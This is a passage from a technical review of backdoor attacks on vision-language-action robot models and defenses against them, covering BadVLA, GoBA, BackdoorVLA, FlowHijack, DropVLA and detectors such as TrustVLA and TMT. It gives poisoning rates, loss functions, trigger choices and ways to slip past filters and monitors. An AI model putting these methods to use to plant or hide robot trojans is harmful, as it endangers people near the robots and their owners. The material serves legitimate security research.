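The BadNets attack is harder to carry out on a robot than on a classifier. It adds the trigger to some training images and pairs them with a wrong output. One wrong label is a failure for a classifier, but the same wrong robot movement can ruin a task at one step and do almost no harm at another, as BadRL's ranking of states showed. Besides the length of robot tasks, Zhou and colleagues list two more obstacles. Images, instructions and actions are closely mixed inside a VLA, and poisoned demonstrations are laborious to design.

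BadVLA tested two versions of this approach. One paired triggered images with a random action. The other trained the model to move as far as possible from the correct action whenever the trigger was present, and weighted this objective equally with the normal task. Both models completed 0% of the LIBERO tasks even without the trigger, so a customer who tested either model would have rejected it.

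The result probably reflects these two baselines more than poisoned data in general. Later attacks such as GoBA and DropVLA have succeeded by altering demonstrations. GoBA gives the robot another task, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. The wrong actions in these attacks follow a consistent pattern that a model can learn alongside its normal tasks.

### Two stages of training

BadVLA treats the model as three parts. A perception module turns the camera image into features, which are long lists of numbers. A backbone combines the features with the instruction, and an action module produces the movement. The attack doesn't train the model on examples of wrong actions.

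In the first stage, the attacker changes how the model represents images that contain the trigger. Training reduces

L₁ = average of ‖f(x) − f_ref(x)‖² − α · average of ‖f(x⁺) − f(x)‖²

Here x is a clean input and x⁺ is the same input with the trigger added. f gives the features of the model being trained, f_ref gives those of a frozen copy of the original model, and α balances the two terms. The first term keeps the features of clean images close to the original ones. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes the features of triggered images away from those of clean images.

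Suppose the features are two numbers and α is 1. The original model gives (1, 0) for an image of a cup and (1, 0.1) for the same image with the trigger. Before training, L₁ is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. If training moves the clean features slightly, to (0.9, 0.1), and the triggered ones to (0, 1), L₁ falls to 0.02 − 1.62 = −1.60. In the real model, the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

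In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the other two parts on clean demonstrations only, reducing

L₂ = −average of log p(a | v, l)

This is ordinary imitation learning. The term p(a | v, l) is the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated action a, given the image v and the instruction l. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 if it is 0.9.

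The backbone and the action module therefore train only on clean features. When the trigger appears, they receive features unlike any in their training, and the robot's movements become incoherent. The attack is untargeted because the attacker doesn't choose these movements.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the term that separates triggered features, the average attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 1.2%. Without the term that protects clean features, the robot completed 74.2% of its normal tasks, compared with 95.9% with the full method. Without the second stage, it completed none of them.

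### What a success rate near 100% means

Zhou and colleagues attacked four versions of OpenVLA on the LIBERO Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites. The triggers were a red mug, a red stick and a block of pixels added to the image. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the four suites, and the attack success rate as *BadVLA* defines it.

| Trigger | Untrojaned, no trigger | Untrojaned, trigger | Trojaned, no trigger | Trojaned, trigger | Attack success |
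|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1% | 97.1% | 95.8% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Red mug | 97.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 1.3% | 97.8% |
| Red stick | 96.7% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 1.3% | 96.1% |

The untrojaned models failed only 3% to 5% of the tasks with the trigger in view, so the trojan caused almost all the failures. The attack success rate falls short of 100% mainly because its formula also penalizes lost clean performance. In the Goal suite, for example, the trojaned model failed every task with the pixel block in view, but the attack success rate was 96.6% because clean success had dropped from 98.3% to 95.0%.

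The figures change in steps of about 1.7 points, which suggests about 60 runs per suite, so a drop of one or two steps in clean performance could easily be chance. With zero successes in 60 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has since lowered that limit by reproducing the attack with 500 runs per suite, in which the robot completed no task with the trigger in view.

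The measure counts every failure equally, whether the robot stops just short of the cup or sweeps the cups off the shelf. A high score therefore shows that an attacker can reliably stop the robot from doing its job, but not that they can make it do anything in particular. Zhou and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work. In the recorded movements, the arm typically began normally, then drifted further and further from its path until it missed the object, which a bystander might take for an ordinary mistake.

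The baseline matters more when the untrojaned model is weaker. Zhou and colleagues also attacked SpatialVLA on three tasks in SimplerEnv, another simulator. The untrojaned model completed 70% to 80% of its runs, and the trojaned one completed 70% without the trigger and none with it. In two of the tasks, this counts as 100% attack success, although the untrojaned model also failed 30% of its runs. All the SimplerEnv figures are multiples of 10%, so each may be based on as few as ten runs.

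BadVLA was less reliable in an independent test. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, planted it in SmolVLA and measured attack success rates of 38% on a cube-sorting dataset and 82% on a pick-and-place dataset. These figures aren't directly comparable with the LIBERO results because they come from recorded camera frames instead of complete robot runs, but they suggest that the attack's success depends on the model and the data.

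### Noise, new tasks and further fine-tuning

A pixel block covering 1% of the image worked less well than larger ones, and the block's position hardly mattered.

Lowering the image quality did little to stop the attack. Zhou and colleagues compressed the images and, in a separate test, added random noise. The average attack success rate was 97.7% under the strongest compression and 94.1% under the strongest noise. The second figure is lower mainly because the noise made the robot worse at its normal tasks. Fu and colleagues repeated both tests, and the robot failed every triggered run.

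Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the trojan carries over to other tasks. A model trojaned on one suite completed no tasks in the other three, with or without the trigger, because it had not learned them. After further fine-tuning on one of these suites, it completed 70% to 100% of the new tasks when the trigger was absent. Attack success was 71% to 100%, and the lowest figure again reflects weak clean performance. In all twelve combinations of suites, the scores are consistent with the robot never completing a task with the trigger in view.

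By contrast, further training on clean data removed BEAT's trojan from a planner after a few steps. BEAT's trojan depends on the agent retaining a particular series of actions, which new training can overwrite. BadVLA's trojan probably persists because it needs only the triggered features to stay unfamiliar, and training on clean images doesn't change that.

INFUSE, an attack published in 2026, hides the trojan in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. In Fu and colleagues' tests, models with this trojan still completed 98% of normal tasks in the Spatial and Object suites after clean fine-tuning. With the trigger in view, they failed all 500 runs in each suite.

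Repairing the weights didn't work well either. Fu and colleagues compared each trojaned model with the clean base model and reset the 20% of modules that had changed most. BadVLA's average attack success rate stayed at 99.9%, while INFUSE's fell to 60.1%. Pruning suspicious units and then fine-tuning the model destroyed its normal abilities. In the one complete test, on the Spatial suite, the repaired INFUSE model failed all 500 runs without the trigger. A customer could try putting the original perception module back, since BadVLA's first stage keeps the features of clean images close to the original ones. The failed reset makes this less promising, though it may not have covered the whole module.

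### TrustVLA: finding the trigger and painting over it

Since the trojan is hard to remove, Fu and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and monitor the model while the robot works. They found two changes that a trigger causes inside models trojaned with BadVLA and INFUSE.

The first concerns uncertainty. OpenVLA divides each camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. For every patch, at every layer of the model, TrustVLA passes the internal numbers through the model's output layer, which gives a score to each of the V entries in its vocabulary. It converts the scores to positive numbers and adds them up to get the total evidence E. The uncertainty of the patch is

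EU = V/(E + 2V)

Suppose the vocabulary has four entries, and the evidence is 4 for a patch of bare table and 12 for a patch showing the cup. The uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20, so the patches are easy to tell apart. If a trigger multiplies the evidence for every patch by ten, the uncertainties become 0.08 and 0.03, and most of the contrast disappears. Fu and colleagues observed this loss of contrast in the late layers of both trojaned models.

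The other change is in attention, the weight a model gives each patch when it combines information. In the late layers, the patches around the trigger receive more attention than they do across the model as a whole. They don't always receive the most, because objects that matter to the task also attract attention.

TrustVLA uses these findings in three steps:

1. It combines five statistics about the evidence into one score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The threshold comes from clean runs alone, so the defender needs no examples of the trigger.
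2. After an alarm, it uses the attention pattern to propose small regions, each at most 16 of the 256 patches. It masks each region in turn and recalculates the score. A region counts as the likely trigger only if masking it brings the score back to normal.
3. It fills in that region from the surrounding image and passes the repaired image to the model. If no region qualifies, it reports the threat instead of attempting a repair.

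The masking in step 2 helps a lot. In a smaller test on BadVLA, the robot completed 88.4% of the triggered tasks with the full method, but only 74.0% when attention alone determined the region.

The table shows the share of tasks that the trojaned robots completed with TrustVLA switched on. Each figure comes from 500 runs. Without a defense, every figure in the two trigger columns was 0%.

| LIBERO suite | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger |
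|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| Long | 92.8% | 84.0% | 92.4% | 86.6% |

TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of the 2,000 triggered BadVLA runs, all 2,000 INFUSE runs and no clean runs. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from the repair. When Fu and colleagues gave the system the trigger's true position, the robot completed an average of 96.1% of the triggered BadVLA tasks, compared with 90.2% when the system had to find the trigger itself. In a diagnostic test on the Long suite, the failures occurred in two cluttered tasks, where filling in part of the image can also erase something the robot needs.

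The results were weaker on π0.5, a newer relative of π0. With BadVLA's trigger in view, the defended robot completed 90.8% of the Spatial tasks but only 60.6% of the Long ones. Fu and colleagues then ran the trojaned π0.5 on a real arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger and 30 trials per task.

| Task | Clean model | Trojaned, no trigger | Trojaned, trigger | Trojaned, trigger, TrustVLA |
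|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 26 | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Place and stack blocks | 30 | 28 | 1 | 24 |

The trojan also lowered normal performance on the strawberry task from 26 successes to 17. An owner with a clean model for comparison might well notice this, so BadVLA may be less stealthy on a real robot than in LIBERO.

In the simulator, an ordinary model call took a little over 100 milliseconds, and the monitoring took 6 to 21 milliseconds per call. The search for the trigger ran in fewer than 8% of calls during triggered runs. Judging by the average times, each search probably took about 400 milliseconds, long enough to interrupt a fast movement. The defender must also be able to read the model's internal numbers and attention, which rules out a model that runs on someone else's servers.

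Fu and colleagues tested only triggers that occupy a small area of the image. They don't claim that TrustVLA works against trigger phrases in the instruction, changes to the whole image or triggers that are part of an object the robot needs. They also tested it against an attacker who knows about the defense and trains the model to keep its internal statistics normal when the trigger appears. TrustVLA still detected all 100 triggered runs, but the test was small and covered two training settings on the Spatial suite, the easiest of the four for TrustVLA.

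### Tests on other attacks

*When Attention Betrays* (2026), by Li, Fu and colleagues, had described a related defense, Bera, five months earlier. Three of the researchers later worked on TrustVLA. Both defenses rely on triggers attracting attention in late layers. Bera masks image patches that are both strongly attended and unusual compared with clean data, then has a separate network reconstruct the image. Unlike TrustVLA, it doesn't check whether masking a region returns the model's internal state to normal. Li, Fu and colleagues tested Bera on real robots and report that it greatly reduced attack success.

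*TMT* (2026) describes a detector for a wider range of attacks and compares it with ten others, including TrustVLA. The detector consists of two small networks trained on clean runs. One learns what the model's input normally looks like, given the previous input, and the other learns how the model's activations normally change from one layer to the next. The detector raises an alarm when either network's error is unusually large.

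The researchers trained the detectors on three tasks from the Long suite and tested them on the other seven, because robots often perform tasks that their monitors weren't trained on. Each cell gives the share of triggered runs detected, then the share of clean runs with a false alarm. ReDiffuser and FIPER come from research on unreliable or failing robot policies, not trojan research.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
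|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |

TrustVLA again caught every BadVLA run, which suggests that the researchers set it up properly. Against GoBA, it raised more alarms in clean runs than in triggered ones. Giving it clean runs from all the tasks hardly improved its detection of GoBA (18.6%). The two signs that Fu and colleagues found therefore seem to be specific to BadVLA and INFUSE, not shared by VLA trojans in general.

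BadVLA is probably an easy attack to detect. Its first stage pushes triggered features as far as possible from clean ones, and most detectors look for large deviations of this kind. Under GoBA, the robot makes ordinary movements toward the wrong goal, so its behavior stands out much less. Users may therefore place too much confidence in a defense tested only on BadVLA.

TMT's results also depend on an earlier attack that its first network detected on a familiar task, because that attack is used to identify which pair of layers the second network should monitor. The first network alone detected only 15.2% of the DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks, so the detector would be much weaker than the table implies if an attacker first showed the trigger during a new task. On a real arm with a GoBA trojan, TMT detected every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did a simple detector that used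 only the robot's joint and gripper readings. Late-2026 attacks aim to lower detection rates, and they did so in Syeda and Elmahallawy's tests.

The TMT researchers also tried to remove the trojans. They ran two versions of each scene, one with the trigger and one without, and had the trojaned model choose its actions from the version without it. They then trained a copy of the model to take those actions in both versions. With the trigger in view, the repaired models completed 92.2% of the tasks for BadVLA, 94.8% for GoBA and 95.5% for DropVLA, compared with almost none before. Performance without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 points. The method needs no clean model, but it needs the trigger, which the owner of a suspect model usually doesn't have. A monitor that has caught a triggered run could supply the camera images, though the owner would still have to work out which object in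 them was the trigger.

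## GoBA and BackdoorVLA: triggers that give the robot another task

BadVLA makes the robot drift until it misses the cup, and one such error is enough to make the task fail. An attacker who wants the robot to fetch something else needs far more control, because every step from the approach to the placement depends on the one before. A robot that completes each of five such steps 90% of the time finishes the whole task only 59% of the time.

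GoBA and BackdoorVLA, both published in autumn 2025, train a VLA to do a task of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appears. Huang and colleagues reran GoBA with 1% of the data poisoned for *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. In one LIBERO suite, the robot failed its instructed task in 94.2% of triggered episodes but completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. In another suite, they recorded how far the robots got through the attacker's task under both attacks. Nearly all of the robots approached the attacker's object. With GoBA, the share of episodes still on course fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the object and letting go of it. With BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45.0 points between letting go and a stable placement.

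### GoBA: an extra object on the table

Zirun Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe GoBA in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. (BadVLA is from a different group, with Xueyang Zhou as first author.) The attacker publishes a dataset or helps collect one, and never touches the model. People made the poisoned demonstrations by manually steering the simulated LIBERO arm. In each one, the arm picks up an extra object on the table and moves it to the right-hand side, while the instruction asks for something else, such as putting the soup in the basket. The main trigger object was a box with a toxic-material label. At the poisoning rate of 10%, each task had about five poisoned demonstrations and 50 clean ones.

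A simple failure rate can't distinguish a robot that pursues the attacker's goal clumsily from one that merely breaks down, so GoBA sorts triggered runs into three levels:

- **Nothing to do.** The gripper touches no object.
- **Try to do.** The gripper touches the attacker's object but doesn't pick it up, or picks it up and doesn't get it to the right place.
- **Success to do.** The robot completes the attacker's task.

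The table averages the results over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | Normal tasks, untrojaned | Normal tasks, trojaned | Nothing | Tries | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 94.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 79.6% | 2.5% | 37.2% | 58.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 97% is therefore for π0 alone. Both models failed their instructed task in about 99% of triggered runs, which is how an untargeted attack would be scored. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap in targeted success between the models to flow matching, but π0 is also much better at its normal tasks, which may matter more.

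The results support their claim of no loss on clean inputs, since only one of the eight combinations of model and suite got worse, by 0.3 points. The small gains probably mean little. The figures for the untrojaned models match those that Huang and colleagues take from published evaluations, so the trojaned and untrojaned models may have been trained and tested differently.

Zirun Zhou and colleagues then varied the movement in the poisoned demonstrations for OpenVLA, with a packet of cookies as the trigger. The arm succeeded in 62.3% of triggered runs when it had to take the cookies to a new place, and in 60.1% when it had to put them in the usual basket. When the cookies were only a signal and the arm had to take the instructed object to a new place, success fell to 49.3%, and in 29.6% of runs the arm touched nothing. Using the object to be picked up as the trigger probably helps because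 the camera shows the robot where to go.

Color also affected success, which rose from 62.3% to 77.3% with plain white packaging. Size had little effect, as success stayed between 47.7% and 54.9% whether the packet had a thousandth of its normal volume (a tenth of its width) or more than three times as much. The paper warns of a household robot that picks up a knife and injures someone, but the attack succeeded least often with a knife, the hardest object to grasp. It succeeded in 25.6% of those runs, and the arm tried and failed in another 59.0%.

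The attack also needs a poisoned demonstration of each task. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 84.9% of the time with 10% of the data poisoned and 66.5% with 2%, which is one poisoned demonstration per task. At 1%, only half the tasks had a poisoned demonstration. The trigger worked only in those tasks, and the average success rate fell to 22.9%.

Zhou and colleagues tried to filter out poisoned demonstrations by clustering all the demonstrations by where the arm's movement ends. This found every poisoned demonstration that ended in the new place, with no false alarms, but judging by the reported accuracy, it missed all those that ended in the basket. An attacker can evade the filter by ending the movement in the basket, and loses only about two points of success. Replaying each recording to check whether it follows its instruction should expose the poisoned ones, but Zhou and colleagues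 expect this would take too much labor for a whole dataset.

### BackdoorVLA: an object and a word

In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues tested six adversarial attacks and three trojans on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, in the same four LIBERO suites. Some of the attacks make the robot fail, and others freeze it or force its gripper open. They found none that made the robot carry out a long task of the attacker's choice, although GoBA had appeared a month earlier, so they built BackdoorVLA to do this.

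BackdoorVLA combines an image trigger with a text trigger. In each poisoned demonstration, the scene includes a popcorn container and the instruction contains the word "magic". The attacker replaces the recorded movement with one from another task in the benchmark. The model then trains normally on a dataset in which 4% of the demonstrations are poisoned. Li and colleagues also trained models with only one kind of trigger. The table gives the share of triggered runs in which the robot carried out the attacker's movement.

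| Model | Image trigger | Text trigger | Both | Normal tasks, model with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.4% | 86.4% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 46.8% | 58.7% | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 41.5% | 55.0% | 48.2% | 75.5% |
| Average | 46.2% | 66.7% | 58.4% | 74.7% |

The best result with both triggers was 100%, for OpenVLA in the Object suite, and the worst was 10%, for π0-fast in the Goal suite. Elsewhere the paper gives π0-fast's average as 43%, not 48%. The three models averaged 28.1% on the long tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this low average to the variety of the tasks and the small number of demonstrations of each.

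The attack was weaker with both the word and the object than with the word alone, which the paper attributes to interference between the two kinds of input during training. But a word is harder to deliver than an object, because someone has to get it into the instruction the robot receives.

The defenses tested on OpenVLA either did little against the attack or made the robot unusable. Adding noise to the images or altering characters in the instruction left the attack's success rate at about 75%. Using a language model to screen instructions for triggers lowered it to 54.7%. Putting a protective sentence in front of every instruction stopped the attack completely, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks too.

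Li and colleagues also ran π0-fast on a Franka Emika arm, a common research robot, with a blue cube and the same word as triggers. One model was trojaned to put a piece of fried chicken in the trash, and another to put it on a plate. On average, they did so in 50% of triggered trials and completed 60% of their normal tasks. A printed adversarial patch made the arm fail in 42.5% of trials, but this is hard to interpret because the trojaned arm failed 40% of its tasks without any trigger.

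### FlowHijack: an inverted cup or an open drawer

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary states of the scene as triggers, which a bystander may be less likely to notice than a popcorn container on a workbench. The triggers are an upside-down cup, an open drawer, a bag in the background, or a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. The attacker fine-tunes π0 with a modified training objective and publishes the result as an improved version.

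When the trigger is present, FlowHijack changes the direction of the early steps a flow-matching model takes to turn noise into a movement. One version steers toward a fixed pose, which paralyzes the arm. The other adds a small constant offset to the correct movement, so the gripper closes beside the object. An extra training term keeps the size of each step normal. Without it, the hand's speed spiked to about three times its usual peak, which a simple speed monitor would catch.

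An and colleagues argue that the later steps amplify the early error, but those steps could also correct it. Suppose the correct movement is 10 cm and the trojan steers toward 13 cm for the first half of the process, bringing the plan to 6.5 cm. If the network then steered toward the correct movement, it would cover the remaining 3.5 cm and finish at 10 cm. The attack therefore probably works because the network carries the wrong direction into the later steps, or because the early steps determine which of several plausible movements the robot makes.

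An and colleagues count any failure of the task as a success for the attack, so FlowHijack has the same aim as BadVLA, though its triggers are more like GoBA's. The table compares the offset version with BadVLA's method, which they adapted to π0.

| LIBERO suite | Object state, BadVLA | Object state, FlowHijack | Background, BadVLA | Background, FlowHijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 62.2% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 88.9% |
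| Goal | 11.2% | 100% | 11.7% | 100% |
| Object | 68.9% | 73.1% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| Spatial | 13.4% | 91.1% | 15.3% | 100% |

With a plain white patch as the trigger, BadVLA's method scored at least 95% in every suite. An and colleagues suggest that it fails on subtler triggers because the model has learned to treat an upright and an inverted cup as nearly the same, and BadVLA has to make the model distinguish them. This explanation fits the results in two of the suites but doesn't explain why the methods score nearly the same in the Object suite.

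Ten thousand steps of further training on clean data lowered FlowHijack's success rate in the Goal suite from 100% to 67.7%. A filter that flags movements ending far from the target cut the fixed-pose version's success rate to 17.8%, but the offset version still succeeded 82.2% of the time.

The real-robot tests used a Franka arm on five desktop tasks and five kitchen tasks. An and colleagues write that the trojaned robot consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they give no success rates. In one of the two cases they describe, a white bag was in the background, and the arm hovered away from an ink bottle and missed it. In the other, a nearby cup had its lid on, and the arm closed its gripper just short of a bowl.

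### Hijacking a whole task with 1% of the data

Huang and colleagues propose an attack on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 that addresses two obstacles. Five poisoned demonstrations among 500 give the model little to learn from, and training on the 495 clean ones keeps pushing the same weights in other directions. Under ordinary training, the clean and poisoned updates conflicted 68% of the time.

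The attack first adjusts the trigger object's texture, size and position until a frozen copy of the model attends to it. It then trains two small sets of added weights, one on the clean demonstrations and one on the poisoned ones, corrects updates that would harm normal behavior, and merges both sets into the model. When the trigger object appears, the robot should pick it up and put it in a specific place, such as on a plate.

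Each cell gives the share of triggered runs in which the robot completed the attacker's task, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | GoBA | BackdoorVLA | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 13.3% | 17.9% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 13.9% | 16.6% | 80.3% |

The new attack averaged 78.2%, compared with 15.5% for BackdoorVLA, the stronger of the two older attacks. It also reduced clean performance less, by 3.8 points compared with 8.7 for GoBA and 9.6 for BackdoorVLA. Most of the gain seems to come from the trigger. In the Spatial suite with OpenVLA-OFT, the adjusted trigger with ordinary training reached 68.8%, while an unadjusted trigger with the full training method reached only 20.4%. The adjusted trigger with the full training method reached 86.4%.

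GoBA's attacker, however, only supplies data, while this attacker needs the model's weights and runs the training. A 1% limit matters most to someone who contributes a few recordings to a shared dataset, and that person couldn't run the training stage. The adjusted trigger might still help them if it also worked on models they hadn't seen, but Huang and colleagues fitted it to each victim model.

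The trojan was fairly resistant to common defenses. Fine-tuning on clean data for 5,000 steps lowered the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%, and blurring the images had about the same effect.

A test on a real robot used an AgileX PiPER arm running π0.5, with a blue cup as the trigger. Each of the four tasks had 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. With the trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%) and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the trigger, it completed the instructed task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a model without the trojan.

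The next table lists the four attacks' best-known figures and their averages. FlowHijack's average covers both of its versions and both kinds of scene trigger.

| Attack | Headline | Average in simulation | Real arm | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA | 97.0% | 77.7% | Not tested | Attacker's task done |
| BackdoorVLA | 100% | 58.4% | 50% | Attacker's task done |
| FlowHijack | 100% | 84% | No rate given | Any failure |
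| 1% attack | 86.4% | 78.2% | 57.5% | Attacker's task done |

### Setting off a trojan by accident

Cups and open drawers are common in kitchens, so a trojan triggered by them could cause harm when nobody intends it, but testing could also be more likely to reveal it.

The clearest measurements come from image classifiers. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers trained models to respond to a bandana and then tried 26 other accessories. More than half of these set off the trojan over 50% of the time. Sunglasses at first seemed a much more specific trigger because three people in the clean training photographs wore eyeglasses. In new models trained without eyeglasses in the clean photographs, all 15 pairs of test sunglasses set off the trojan every time.

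Triggers that depend on an arrangement of objects may activate by accident less often. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes an object-detector trojan that responds to the relative position of two objects. It activated wrongly in 0.47% to 3.92% of video frames, often when the objects were close to the chosen arrangement. Even a low rate per frame could produce many false activations in a robot that takes in new images all day. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) adds that an attacker can't anticipate every object that resembles the trigger.

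For VLAs, researchers have tested only close variants of the trigger, in simulation. Zirun Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on the original cookie packet also completed the attacker's task in 56.5% of runs with a packet covered in random noise, but they found no such transfer with plain packets. Packets of a different size from the one used in training usually failed to set off the trojan, although a normal packet did work on a model trained with one more than three times as large. In FlowHijack's tests, the robot failed about 10% of the time with an upright or fallen cup, which An and colleagues present as evidence that the trojan stays dormant. But the same robots failed only 2% to 6% of their tasks without a trigger, so a few of the failures with a cup may be false activations.

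None of these studies measured how often a trojaned robot misbehaves while working among everyday clutter. Some of BEAT's planners attacked in most scenes that lacked the trigger until their training included matched pairs of images, which suggests that the rate could be high if the attacker takes no precautions.

One precaution against accidental activation is to require two signals. Syeda and Elmahallawy combine an unusual starting pose of the arm with a faint pattern over the camera image, and they train the robot to behave normally when only one of the two is present. BackdoorVLA also uses two signals, but its single-trigger tests used separately trained models, so they don't show whether the word or the container alone would activate the combined version. *State Backdoor* (2026) relies on the starting pose alone, which leaves nothing for a bystander to see. Real arms don't always start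 from exactly the same position, so its risk of accidental activation would depend on how precisely the model learns the pose.

Everyday triggers also complicate defense. If the trigger can't be separated from an object the robot needs, such as the drawer it has to open, Fu and colleagues aim only for TrustVLA to detect the problem and stop safely. An owner could also test a robot with many different objects around it, in ordinary and odd positions. This might reveal a trigger such as an inverted cup, but is less likely to reveal one that needs two signals.

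### From LIBERO to homes and factories

In these experiments, the poisoned demonstrations and the tests share the same simulated scenes. Models that have memorized LIBERO's layouts may also memorize the trigger's position. This is a concern because in GoBA's test with 1% poisoning, the trigger didn't carry over even to other tasks in the same suite. FlowHijack did better within its scenes, succeeding at least 95% of the time when the cup was in three different places or between half and twice its normal size.

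The real arms worked in laboratory scenes set up for the experiments, on tasks for which they had demonstrations. Huang and colleagues say they have not explored unseen environments or new arrangements of objects. Within those limits, the two attacks with measured rates made the robots do the attacker's task nearly as often as they did their own, at 50% against 60% for BackdoorVLA and 57.5% against 60% for the 1% attack. The robot's own skill may therefore be the main limit, in which case better robots would also do the attacker's task more reliably. GoBA's results also suggest this, with π0 far ahead of OpenVLA.

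A factory cell resembles these experiments more than a home does. Its layout stays fixed, the robot repeats a few tasks, and its owner usually records demonstrations there. The trojaned industrial arm that drops a black screw was tested under such conditions. In a home, the camera angle, lighting and clutter differ from the training data, and VLAs often fail there even without a trojan. An attacker would therefore find it harder to make a household robot complete a chosen task than to make it fail.

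## DropVLA, SilentDrift and TrapVLA: triggers that alter one movement

Three attacks published between October 2025 and August 2026 alter a single movement and leave the rest of the task unchanged. The robot lifts the cup as usual but opens its gripper on the way to the shelf, or it closes the gripper a few centimeters to the left of the cup.

Altering one movement can do more harm than making the whole task fail. An arm that never reaches the cup usually leaves it on the table, but a gripper that opens in mid-air may drop a glass or a knife on whatever is below. An object released 30 centimeters above a table lands in a quarter of a second, too quickly for anyone to step in.

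Owners can also mistake a triggered drop for an ordinary fault, because robots drop things anyway. Suppose a robot fails 5% of its tasks, and an attacker raises that to 6% with occasional triggered drops. The owner would need about 8,000 runs each of this robot and a clean one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Huang and colleagues argue instead that hijacking a whole task may pose a greater safety risk than disrupting the robot's behavior, because the robot then completes several steps of the attacker's choosing. They didn't measure harm, and which attack is more dangerous probably depends on what the robot is holding. A hijacked robot could carry a knife to a chosen place, while a dropped knife mostly endangers whatever is underneath. But a backdoor that causes a single wrong movement can be much easier to plant than one that hijacks a whole task.

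### DropVLA: opening the gripper on cue

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a VLA open its gripper when a trigger appeared. The attacker adds a few altered demonstrations to someone else's fine-tuning data and has no access to the model or the training code. The trigger is a red dot in a corner of the camera image, the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction, or both.

In an altered demonstration, the trigger appears while the robot is holding an object, and the recorded gripper command changes from "closed" to "open". The arm's recorded path stays the same. The training software cuts each demonstration into overlapping eight-step segments, called action chunks. If the attacker changed only one step, the chunk starting a step later would train the model to keep the gripper closed on almost the same image, with the same red dot. Xu and colleagues avoid this contradiction by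 changing the command over several consecutive steps.

DropVLA fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 demonstrations from LIBERO's Spatial suite. In the tests, the trigger appeared once the robot had lifted the object above a set height, and the attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Demonstrations altered | Red dot | Word | Both |
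|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% | 98.2% |

A rate of 0.31% is about one poisoned demonstration across all ten tasks, whereas GoBA needed one for each task. Opening the gripper is the same action in every task, so the model doesn't have to relearn it for each one. The red-dot trojan also worked in 96.3% of the usable runs on the Goal suite, which the model had never trained on. Without the trigger, the robots kept between 95.5% and 99.2% of a clean model's success rate.

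The trigger word was far less reliable. At 1.25%, the standard deviation across the three runs was 57 points, which means the trojan worked almost perfectly in two runs and hardly at all in the third. At 0.31%, it worked in only one run.

The models trained with both triggers had in effect learned only the dot. Removing the word left the success rate at 100%, and removing the dot cut it to 1%. Training on both signals together is therefore not enough to make a trojan that needs both. The attacker also has to train on each signal alone, as Syeda and Elmahallawy did.

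The dot's position mattered much more than its shape, size or opacity. When Xu and colleagues moved it to the center of the image, the dot-only model's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%.

On average, the gripper opened 7 to 9 milliseconds of simulated time after the dot appeared. Simulated time pauses while the model computes. A real robot would react more slowly because it has to wait for the model's next prediction.

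Xu and colleagues then tested the attack on a Franka arm running π0-fast, with a blue cube as the trigger and 4% of the data poisoned. It succeeded in 20% of 200 trials (95% confidence interval about 15% to 26%). They suggest that the moving camera lowered the success rate. The cube stays still on the table, but its position in the image shifts as the arm moves, and the simulated trojan was sensitive to such shifts. The model and trigger also differed from those in the simulation, which may have contributed.

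### SilentDrift: small offsets that add up

*SilentDrift* exploits the fact that many VLAs output movements in chunks, with each step given as a change from the robot's current position rather than as a target position. An error in one step therefore carries over to every later step, and the robot gets no new image with which to correct it until the chunk ends.

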